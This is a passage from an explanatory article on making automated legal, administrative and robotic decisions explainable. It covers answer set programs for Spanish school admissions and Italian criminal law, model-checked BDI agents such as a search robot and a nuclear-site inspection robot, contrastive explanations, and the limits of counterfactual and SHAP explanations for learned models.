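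Each alternative requirement gets its own rule, and requirements that must all be met go into one rule. A student must meet one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby.

**Exceptions.** The main rule awards a place if the student meets the requirements and the program finds no exception. The only exception is for students from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section but have no certificate of the required level of English.

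**Ambiguity.** A student from another district can count as living nearby in a case of *force majeure*, an unforeseeable event outside anyone's control. The regulations do not list such events in advance. The program therefore has a pair of rules like the donkey's:

```
force_majeure   :- not n_force_majeure.
n_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

They produce one answer that assumes force majeure and another that does not.

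A school has discretion to add its own criterion if the criterion serves the purpose of the law and does not discriminate unlawfully. If the criterion passes both tests, the program again produces two answers, one in which the school applies it and one in which the school does not.

**Unknown facts.** Programmers can record that there is evidence for a fact or evidence against it. If they record neither, the program considers both the possibility that the fact is true and the possibility that it is false.

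The team ran the program on six test students:

| Student | Main facts | Place? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | Yes | Recorded facts |
| 2 | Same as student 1, but no English certificate | No | The language exception |
| 3 | Large family and English certificate, but no sibling and another district | Yes | An assumption of force majeure |
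| 4 | Sibling at the school; income benefit and English certificate unknown | Yes | An assumption that both unknown facts are true |
| 5 | Foreign student who meets no ordinary requirement | Yes | The school's choice to favour foreign students |
| 6 | Member of an ethnic group that the school wants to favour | No | The criterion is unlawful |

Each answer comes with a tree in plain language. The tree for student 3 contains the line "it is assumed that 'force_majeure' holds", so an official can see that the place depends on a judgment the program did not make. The official can then ask for a place *without* force majeure, and the program finds no way to award one. The tree for student 6's refusal shows that the school's criterion would promote diversity but is illegal because it discriminates by race.

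The program automates the part of a decision that a judge can check and leaves the discretionary choice to the school. This fits the way Spanish courts review officials' decisions. A judge can check whether an authority followed the procedure, established the facts and stayed within the law, but cannot replace its choice among lawful options. Most Spanish legal scholars also reject full automation of discretionary decisions.

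The exercise is a small test, however. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues call it a benchmark, but they give no run times for the six students and do not compare the answers with the places schools actually awarded. The program also leaves out the points used to decide who gets in when a school has more applicants than places. A full explanation of a refusal based on points would have to compare the student with other applicants, which is much harder to do in a readable tree.

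The pattern for unknown facts would have helped Ana. If Office A's programmer had applied it to compensation, the program would have produced two results, a grant that assumes her savings are compensation and a refusal that assumes they are not. A caseworker would have seen that the claim depended on a question nobody had asked. But each unknown fact can double the number of possibilities, so somebody has to decide which facts the pattern should cover.

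Bouche-Pillon and colleagues' system advises law enforcement agencies on whether they may process or share data. If no rule gives an answer, the system reports that the case is undecided and prompts the user for the facts most likely to settle it. If the rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert. Once it reaches a decision, it cites the legal sources of the rules it used.

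### Criminal judgments in Italy

Criminal law has more vague terms than school admissions rules, and courts have often interpreted those terms differently. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) wrote some articles of the Italian Criminal Code as an answer set program. They intend the program to support judges and lawyers, and they advise against letting it decide cases.

Under Italian law, how closely an object was attached to the victim's body can determine whether grabbing it is robbery or the lesser offence of snatch theft. The criminal code gives no scale for this, so the program has several levels of attachment and produces an answer set for each. If a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, the user adds that fact and the program discards the answer sets that conflict with it.

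The program also reports contradictions between courts. In 2008 Italy's highest court treated neck pain as an illness, which can make an attack count as personal injury. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it is merely pain. Lawyers usually prefer a higher court's ruling to a lower court's and a newer ruling to an older one, but here the two principles conflict. The program adds a "contradiction" to its answer instead of choosing between the rulings.

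Another component learns new rules from past judgments, for example that a slap counts as damage to the victim. Because earlier judgments do not bind Italian courts as the code does, the program marks every conclusion that relies on a learned rule. The learned rules are easy to read, but a person first had to write out the examples and, for some offences, the candidate rules the component could choose from. Dovier and colleagues admit that translating the code by hand could become a bottleneck. They tried a language model for one legal concept, and it got the meaning wrong.

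They chose a conventional solver partly because they distrust s(CASP), which they say can return an answer even if the program as a whole contradicts itself. Its designers had partly guarded against this by making it check for certain kinds of contradiction with every query, but the criticism may still apply to contradictions that are harder to spot. This matters to a judge because a conclusion might come from inconsistent rules. The greater danger for someone like Ana is a tool that leaves out negative conditions, as xclingo, one of XAI-LAW's two explanation tools, does.

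*Explaining Discretionary Judicial Decisions Using Answer Set Programming* applies the method to a judge's own reasoning. It encodes the facts of a child custody case and the judge's stated evaluation of them. The analysis shows how much weight the judge implicitly gave each factor and where the stated reasons cannot support the outcome.

### Can people read the rules and the proofs?

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, extend the case for logic from legal decisions to ethical ones. They argue that people will trust a machine only if it can explain its decisions, even if it has been proven to behave well. They think logic programs suit this purpose because people can easily understand the rules. Logic programs also handle exceptions well, and ethical rules tend to have them.

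They treat readability as a recognised advantage of logic, and for a rule as short as Ana's they are surely right. The advantage is less obvious for some of the systems they review. EthEl, which decides when to remind a patient to take medication, gives each ethical duty a weight and prefers the action with the highest total. A person can read the sum without knowing why one duty weighs more than another.

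Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, doubt that a system is explainable just because it uses symbols that people can read. The first expert systems, which imitated specialists by applying stored rules, already printed the rules behind each conclusion. Critics complained that these printouts did not reveal the system's general goals or strategy. Similarly, Ana's tree shows that savings above €10,000 exclude her, but not why the law has such a limit. She does not need the reason to correct her file, but she would need it to challenge the limit itself.

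A more practical objection is that real proofs are too long to read. A heart-failure adviser written for s(CASP), based on nearly 80 pages of medical rules, shows that they need not be. Its explanation for recommending one drug takes about 25 lines. Arias, Carro and colleagues describe several features that keep trees short:

- The tree contains only what the answer needs and leaves out unrelated rules.
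- If the program has already proved something, the tree marks it "already justified" and does not repeat the proof.
- The user can choose among three levels of detail and open or close branches on a web page.
- Programmers can attach a sentence in ordinary language to each condition.

Producing the explanation made the program at most 15% slower. It took 0.35 seconds, while xclingo took almost two minutes because it worked through 1,024 answer sets, most of which differed only in treatments irrelevant to the question. In the Italian program, though, xclingo took less than a tenth of a second on average.

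The wording still needs work. The tree for student 2 in Madrid includes a line about a criterion "Var0 not equal foreign_student", which would mean nothing to a parent. Eiter and colleagues also point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. For Ana, the answer to "why a refusal and not a grant?" is just two lines of the tree, those about her savings and the missing evidence.

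Shortening can also remove something the person needs. If Ana had lived in the country for only eight months, the second dual rule would apply and the tree would stop there. She could wait four months, reapply, and only then discover that her savings were also a problem. The s(CASP) designers leave out such additional grounds to avoid what they regard as redundant proofs, and suggest an option for users who want them all. A benefits office should use that option for every refusal.

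The most serious omission would be the line about missing evidence. In its shorter modes, s(CASP) shows conditions that rest on a lack of evidence only if the user asks for them, and xclingo does not show them at all. xclingo's explanation of the donkey's sale includes the fact that the donkey is old but not that it is not a musician. Its explanation for Ana would likewise give her €12,000 in savings as the reason she was excluded, but omit "no evidence that her savings are compensation".

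## Build machines that act on stated reasons

Unlike Office A's program, which answers one question about one file and then stops, a robot has to keep making decisions while its surroundings change. An explanation of its behaviour must therefore include the goal it was pursuing and the information it had when it acted. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposed building robots and vehicles around a program that stores both explicitly. Engineers could then prove in advance that the program decides correctly, and users could query it afterwards for its reasons.

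### Separating decisions from controls

An unmanned aircraft of this kind has three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as engines and sensors. The middle layer is an autopilot, which makes the constant small adjustments needed to fly to a given destination. The top layer is a program called an agent, which chooses the destination and steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

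The agent works with simpler information than the layers below it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite system in which the controls use measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent uses statements such as "a thruster is broken". Another component translates between the two. A computer can examine every combination of a few such statements, but not every possible pressure and position.

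These agents are called BDI agents, after their beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements the agent has stored about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the plans it has adopted to achieve them. People explain each other's behaviour in these terms, but here the terms refer to lists in a computer's memory.

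### One decision, step by step

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake. The search area is a grid, and the robot's sensors detect only people in its own square. Its goal is to be able to leave, which requires it either to find someone or to conclude that the area is empty. This is one of its plans, slightly shortened, in the agent programming language Gwendolen:

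```
+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
    <- +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1);
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the goal of leaving. The braces contain conditions on the agent's beliefs, where `B` means "the agent believes" and `~B` means "the agent does not believe". The steps of the plan follow the arrow. A plus sign adds a belief, a minus sign removes one, and `move_to` is a command to the motors.

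Suppose the robot is in square (0,0) and its sensors detect nobody. The agent then goes through one decision cycle:

1. It reads the sensors and updates its beliefs. It gains no belief that a person is in (0,0).
2. It processes any messages it has received.
3. It selects the goal of leaving and looks for a plan with a matching trigger and true conditions. The plan above qualifies, with (0,1) as the unchecked square.
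4. It carries out the plan. It records (0,0) as empty, changes its stored position to (0,1) and sends the motors there.

The cycle then starts again. If the sensors detect someone in (0,1), another plan applies, and the agent sends a message to a second robot that can lift rubble.

The robot left (0,0) because the plan's conditions were met. It had no belief that anyone was there, and it had another square to check. But the condition `~B human(X,Y)` again uses negation as failure, so it carries the same risk as in Ana's case. If the robot's sensors miss a survivor, it marks that square as empty.

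### Checking every decision in advance

Model checking is a mechanical examination of every state a program can reach, to see whether a stated property always holds. The property has to be written in a precise language. Temporal logic provides one by adding symbols for time to ordinary logic: □ means "always" and ◊ means "eventually". For agents, researchers also add the belief operator B. Dennis and colleagues checked this property of the search robot:

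□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Under this property, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This rules out a robot that stops searching early.

The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) tests such a property as follows:

1. It runs the agent's program on a special version of Java that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation.
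2. Each time the agent asks for sensor information, a test environment chooses at random whether a person is visible.
3. AJPF treats each random choice as a fork and follows both branches.
4. Along each branch it compares the agent's stored beliefs with the property.
5. If a branch violates the property, AJPF reports the sequence of events as a counterexample. If none does, it has proved the property for that program and test environment.

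Many model checkers examine a simplified model that someone has to write first. AJPF runs the agent's own code, so engineers don't have to worry that the model and the real program differ. But checking a real program usually takes much longer.

A failed proof can also be useful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a failed attempt to prove that a satellite would always return to its path after a broken fuel line knocked it off course. The attempt revealed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

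They also checked an agent for unmanned aircraft against three of Britain's Rules of the Air, including the duty to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. They point out that safety assessments of ordinary aircraft usually just assume the pilot will try to fly safely. With an agent, an assessor can check this assumption.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the agent's decisions given its beliefs, but it does not show that the beliefs are true. The search robot can satisfy its property and still leave a survivor under the rubble. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit because nobody can model the real world exactly. They think it is most important to prove that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. If harm still occurs, the cause is an inaccurate belief, and they call the agent "innocent". They compare it to a competent person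 who makes the safest choice possible with the information available.

A proof about the real world needs further assumptions. To show that the search robot will find a person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that its motors take it to the position it records, and that the person stays still. They then proved the claim for a three-by-three grid. Engineers using this method must state each assumption, so others can test or dispute it.

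Passing this kind of test is not enough to protect someone whose rights are at stake. Office A's program would pass because it never refuses anyone whose file shows they are entitled to support, but Ana would still go without it. She could at least learn from the proof that the fault lies in the file or the written rules, not in how the program applied them.

Engineers can also prove the wrong property. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Gwendolen agent for a simulated taxi. Its specification requires that, if a collision is unavoidable, the agent choose an obstacle that would cause low damage, or moderate damage if there is no better option. "Damage" means damage to the taxi, so a real car with this property might hit a pedestrian to avoid a wall. Fernandes and colleagues meant to demonstrate the verification method,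 not to design a real car, but the model checker could not have detected that the property ignores people.

### A safety agent for a nuclear site

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied the approach to a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot uses ROS, popular software for connecting a robot's components. Ordinary navigation software steers the robot, and a Gwendolen agent stops it if it gets too close to an obstacle.

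The agent therefore supervises the robot without choosing where it goes. In Muehlhauser's (2014) interview *Michael Fisher on Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher had already noted a trend towards adding a "monitor" or "governor" that assesses a robot's proposed actions. This arrangement is easier to introduce than a new decision-maker because engineers can keep their navigation software.

The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan:

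```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A separate piece of Java code reads the laser sensor and adds the belief `too_close` when the shortest distance is under 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to check this property:

□(B too_close ⇒ ◊ B stopped)

Whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped.

Benjumea and colleagues also had to make sure that the navigation software could not override the agent. A component between the two systems replaces every movement command with a speed of zero when the agent sends a stop request, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. They proved that it works this way for a version written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, but the robot runs a Python version.

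The property proved in AJPF is weaker than the requirement. AJPF cannot express a time limit, so "immediately" became "eventually", and a robot that took a minute to stop would satisfy the property. The agent also adds the belief `stopped` itself, straight after sending the command, so the belief does not show that the wheels have stopped turning. The property may also hold trivially. The code printed in the paper supplies `stopped` at random but never `too_close`, and if the complete environment does not supply `too_close` either, the situation the property describes never arises.

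The physical tests are therefore important. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. In a simulated nuclear store, the agent had to intervene so often that the team adjusted the navigation settings. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping is not always safe, for example beside a hazard. Their two systems also share a computer and a laser sensor, so a single fault could disable both. The team intends to separate the systems in a final version.

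### A rover that answers questions

Safe-ROS has no component for explaining decisions to an operator. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design, not yet built at the time, that includes one. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, and learned models do narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. All the robot's information passes through a "Central Executive", which consists of the agent and the Explainer. Much like an accident recorder for robots, the Explainer stores the sensor readings, the beliefs derived from them and the reasons for each choice of plan.

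Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C. When the operator asks why it went to C instead of B, the Explainer cites the obstacle and the rule against collisions. It could also show a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check whether the agent's belief was true, which a proof about the agent's decisions cannot establish.

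A nuclear inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer would then have the agent evaluate the instruction without moving, and report that X is too close to a storage drum. Inspectors could use such questions to test the safety rules before the software runs on a real robot. However, programmers would probably have to modify existing agents to allow these trial runs.

### "Why did you do that instead of this?"

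The operator's question about Waypoint C is contrastive, meaning it is about why the rover did one thing instead of another. It concerns something that actually happened, unlike the counterfactual explanations the EU court considered. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for answering contrastive questions automatically.

The method uses a goal-plan tree, a branching diagram of the ways an agent can reach its goals. Each end point is an action, with conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow. Every other point is a goal with branches below it. The agent must complete all the branches for some goals and choose one for others. A branch can have a condition that must be true before the agent may choose it.

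An agent that fetches coffee, an example from *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, has this tree:

```
Get coffee (choose one)
    Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
        Get a staff card (choose one)
            Take own card, if the agent has one
            Take a colleague's card, if one is available
        Go to the kitchen
        Get the coffee
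    Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
        Go to her office
        Get a coffee pod
        Get the coffee
    Shop coffee, if the agent has money (in order)
        Go to the shop
        Pay
        Get the coffee
```

Suppose the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you take your own card?" To answer, the method starts from that action and works up the tree:

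1. It collects the goals that the action served. It skips "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. It adds the conditions that made the action possible.
3. Wherever the agent had a choice, it adds the conditions that ruled out other branches.
4. If other branches were available, it adds the agent's preference for the one it chose. Winikoff calls such preferences "valuings".

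The full answer has six factors. If the person asks instead, "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two of them remain:

| Factor | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|
| Goal: get kitchen coffee | No |
| Belief: a staff card is available | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | No |
| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | No |
| Belief: the agent has its own card | Yes |
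| Preference: its own card over a colleague's | Yes |

The method can drop the other four because both actions are ways to get a staff card. Everything above that goal in the tree would explain taking either card, so it does not help explain the choice between them.

The alternative determines how much shorter the answer gets. If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of going to the shop, all six factors remain, because those two actions branch apart at the top of the tree. If the question implies an alternative without naming it, the method includes every factor relevant to at least one possible alternative.

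To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 points each and compared the two kinds of answer for every action and every valid alternative. When full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same as the full answers grew. This is promising for large agents, although the trees were at most five levels deep.

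### Did people find the answers useful?

Winikoff also ran an online experiment with adults fluent in English. He received 161 responses and kept 104 after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third none, with about 35 people in each group.

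Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). But when participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The two groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

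In two situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In one of these situations, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation gave four reasons, including that the robot wanted to cook pancakes and that it wanted to make pancakes. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Another possibility is that readers doubted a system that gave such obvious reasons.

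The contrastive explanation for the same action was "I did this because I have a spatula." It explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake, a question participants may not have had in mind, and left out that the first side was ready. Most people who had a preference chose the full version for this action, and Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. An earlier survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short.

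In two of the three drone situations, the task was to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations did not contain this mistake, which could account for part of their advantage in the drone result. The systems behaved sensibly in all six situations, so the experiment measured whether explanations increase justified trust. It did not test whether they help people notice a bad decision, which is what Ana needs.

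Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found a similar preference for selected reasons. They asked 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups it was meant to load. Participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action, such as the robot's inability to open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.38 on average. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and a general goal alone scored 1.59.

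People were also more likely to want an explanation when they were surprised, with each additional point on a five-point scale of surprise roughly tripling the odds. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that stores, for each action, a list of the actions a user would expect to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it.

### Reasons that match what happened

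An explanation drawn from a designer's plans may not match what the program did. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's explanations should come from the plans it carried out, not from a model of what it should have done. This is close to what the EU court requires of companies, and a BDI agent can do it fairly easily if it logs its beliefs and choices as it runs.

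Sometimes the person and the agent disagree about the facts. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) treat explanation as a conversation in which each side gradually reveals its record of the events, beliefs and plans behind an action, until they find where the records differ. This would suit Ana better than a fixed answer, because comparing her record with the program's would lead her to the missing entry even if she had never heard of the exception.

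### What if the agent has 100,000 rules?

All the agents described here are small, and a large one might be much harder to understand. In the 2014 interview, Muehlhauser suggested that a system with 200 logical rules might well be more transparent than a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes. But he doubted this would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A user can at least get the probability of something from the Bayes net, which may not be possible with a system of rules.

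Fisher replied that the rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but that proof methods scale less well. His solution is to keep the agent as small as possible and leave the details to the lower layers. He hoped that 1,000 rules about beliefs and goals, or even 100, could replace 100,000 nodes.

Fisher is right that a person can still read any single rule in a large agent, but understanding how the rules behave together is harder. The satellite tried to go to two places at once because of an interaction between goals and plans that looked reasonable separately. Contrastive answers help explain a particular decision because they leave out irrelevant parts of the tree, but they do not give an engineer an overview of the whole agent.

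Keeping the agent small also means that some of the reasons for its behaviour lie in other software. Fisher explained that separate planning software produces the possible plans and the agent only chooses between them, so the agent may be unable to explain why a better route was not among them. The reasons for its beliefs can also lie elsewhere. If a learned model wrongly classifies a shadow as an obstacle, the rover in the nuclear store can truthfully report that it turned away because it believed there was an obstacle. The operator needs a method for explaining learned models to find out why the model misclassified the shadow.

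## Explain a learned model from outside

A learned model stores no readable conditions or goals that a program could print as its reasons. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods to work out afterwards why a model produced a particular result. They call the answer a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods treat the model as a black box. They alter the input behind one decision, record how the model's output changes, and summarise the pattern.

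Explaining a model from outside leaves developers free to use whichever model predicts best. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of a program that judges whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. No short set of rules could do this accurately, because the vocabulary is too large and words like "not" change the meaning of other words too much. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, add that developers usually have to sacrifice accuracy to make a model compact enough to understand. A black-box method avoids this by explaining one decision at a time. Critics who would drop opaque models altogether dispute that doing so would sacrifice much accuracy.

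The operator also doesn't need to reveal the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, noted that companies want to protect their trade secrets, and that a layperson would understand little of a system with millions of linked variables. They named three purposes for explanations: to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. In their view, none of these requires knowledge of the system's internal logic. Two of the three authors had just argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, but all three wanted operators to go beyond the law and explain every decision, favourable or not, even if a human had taken part.

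### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which the EU court later suggested a judge could accept. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, so that it describes what philosophers call the "closest possible world" in which the person gets the loan.

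Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the search for this change as an optimisation problem:

minimise θ(δ) subject to h(x ⊕ δ) = y′

Here x is the person's data, δ is a change to it, and ⊕ means applying the change. The model's decision is h, the decision the person wants is y′, and θ measures how hard the change is to make.

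Office B's model has only two inputs, so a reader can try every change to Ana's data. The simplest way to measure the size of a change is to count the inputs it alters.

| Change | New score | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | Refused | 0 |
| Savings of €10,000 or less | 0.3 | Accepted | 1 |
| At least 24 months' residence | 0.6 | Refused | 1 |
| Both | 0.2 | Accepted | 2 |

The cheapest change that works is to the savings.

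When a model has more inputs, the counterfactual depends heavily on how the operator measures the size of a change to them. A person can spend money in a day but cannot reach a given age any sooner. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals and considering which facts the person can change.

They also point out that a counterfactual describes only what a decision depends on, which may not reflect how the world works. Someone who trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn would trust the colleague less if they had been born under another sign, but this does not make astrology a good reason for trust.

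Finding the smallest change is much harder for large models. According to results collected by Artelt and colleagues, efficient methods exist for a single decision tree or a simple weighted sum. For neural networks and for collections of trees like Rotterdam's, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

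Accepting a nearly optimal answer does not help either, at least in theory. Artelt and colleagues studied a version of the problem that balances the size of the change against how close the new score comes to the desired one. They proved that, for several common types of model with yes-or-no inputs, no efficient method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best, unless that general belief is wrong.

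These results concern the worst cases, and approximate searches often find useful explanations. But commonly used software returns a change that works without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. For example, it might return a €10,000 increase in an applicant's savings when €2,000 would have been enough.

### SHAP values

Another popular method divides a score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called it SHAP and based it on Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the model's average score and reveals the person's data one input at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected score when it is revealed. Because this change can depend on what is already known, the method averages over all possible orders:

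φᵢ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set J of inputs other than i. The term v(J) is the average score when the inputs in J are fixed at the person's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before i.

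Suppose that half of Office B's applicants have high savings (S = 1), half have short residence (R = 1), and the two are independent. The four possible scores are then equally common, with these averages:

- With nothing known about Ana, the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.5.
- With only her savings known, the average of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.75.
- With only her residence known, the average of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.6.
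- With both known, the score is 0.9.

| Order | Credit to savings | Credit to residence |
|---|---|---|
| Savings first | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Residence first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.275 | 0.125 |

The average score plus the two SHAP values is 0.5 + 0.275 + 0.125 = 0.9, which is Ana's score.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only SHAP has all three of these desirable properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. This gives SHAP a firmer basis than methods whose designers chose the weights by trial and error.

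The proof does not specify how to compute the averages when inputs are related. Suppose four in five applicants with high savings had short residence, and four in five of the others had long residence. With the same model and the same data for Ana, her residence gets a SHAP value of 0.155 if the averages include this link, and 0.11 if they leave it out, as a widely used version of SHAP does.

Exact calculation is also impractical for a model with many inputs unless there are shortcuts, because the number of sets doubles with every extra input. For Rotterdam's 315 inputs, the number of sets is 95 digits long. Software therefore relies on sampling or on methods designed for a particular type of model.

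Residence never affects a decision at Office B. The office refuses all applicants with high savings, who score 0.6 or 0.9, and accepts all the others, who score 0.2 or 0.3. But in Ana's SHAP values, residence accounts for almost a third of the difference between her score and the average, so she could easily think it contributed to her refusal. SHAP normally explains the score and does not take account of the threshold of 0.5.

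### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose Office B replaced its model with another one. The new model has the same inputs and threshold, but treats some applicants very differently:

| Applicant | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high savings nor short residence | 0.2, accepted | 0.5, accepted |
| High savings only | 0.6, refused | 0.45, accepted |
| Short residence only | 0.3, accepted | 0.15, accepted |
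| Both, like Ana | 0.9, refused | 0.9, refused |

The average score is still 0.5. It rises to 0.675 once Ana's savings are known, or to 0.525 once her residence is known. Savings therefore get a SHAP value of 0.275, the average of 0.175 and 0.375, and residence gets 0.125, the average of 0.025 and 0.225. Ana's score and both SHAP values are the same as before.

She might want to know whether to wait ten months and apply again. Under the first model, waiting would bring her score down to 0.6, and Office B would still refuse her. Under the second, her score would be 0.45, and the office would accept her. She cannot work out from her SHAP values which of these would happen.

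This is because two SHAP values are not enough to determine all four scores. Together with Ana's score, they fix the average of the four scores and the gap between "high savings only" and "short residence only", which is 0.3 in both models. The other three scores can still vary together. The counterfactual about savings does not distinguish the models either, because under both, Office B would accept Ana if her savings were €10,000 or less.

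### What an explanation can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied this ambiguity in general. They first published their results in 2025 and revised them in November 2026. Their test of whether an explanation is informative works as follows:

1. Start with every function the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. The recipient may know, for example, that it is a decision tree.
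2. Keep only the functions that give the recipient's actual score.
3. From these, keep only the functions for which the explanation would also be correct.
4. Draw a random sample of other people, and compare the combinations of scores that the functions left after steps 2 and 3 can give them.

The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample for which step 3 has made some combination of scores impossible. In symbols, with F for the remaining functions and S here for the sample:

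Pr( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

An uninformative explanation does not let the recipient conclude anything certain about how the model treats any such sample of other people, beyond what the score already implied. If the recipient's own data change, for example after ten more months of residence, they are in effect another person's data.

Günther and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, gradients and anchors. Gradients measure how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the person, together with its precision, the proportion of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision as that person. "If savings exceed €10,000, refuse" is an anchor with perfect precision for Office B's first model.

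| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, unless precision is perfect | The tree's depth has a known limit, or precision is perfect |
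| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes tested | It is informative for all of them |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with that person's data. If the inputs are continuous, a random sample of other people will almost certainly include nobody who shares a value. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny box, give that box any score, and adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average. The original person's SHAP values therefore stay the same whatever scores the people in the sample get.

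A nearest counterfactual is more useful because everyone closer to the recipient than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the recipient. But Artelt and colleagues found nearest counterfactuals hard to compute, and in practice the recipient usually gets a counterfactual without this guarantee.

Günther and colleagues proved that explanations that are uninformative on their own remain uninformative when any finite number of them are combined, with an exception for overlapping anchors. The results hold even if the operator is honest and the calculations are exact.

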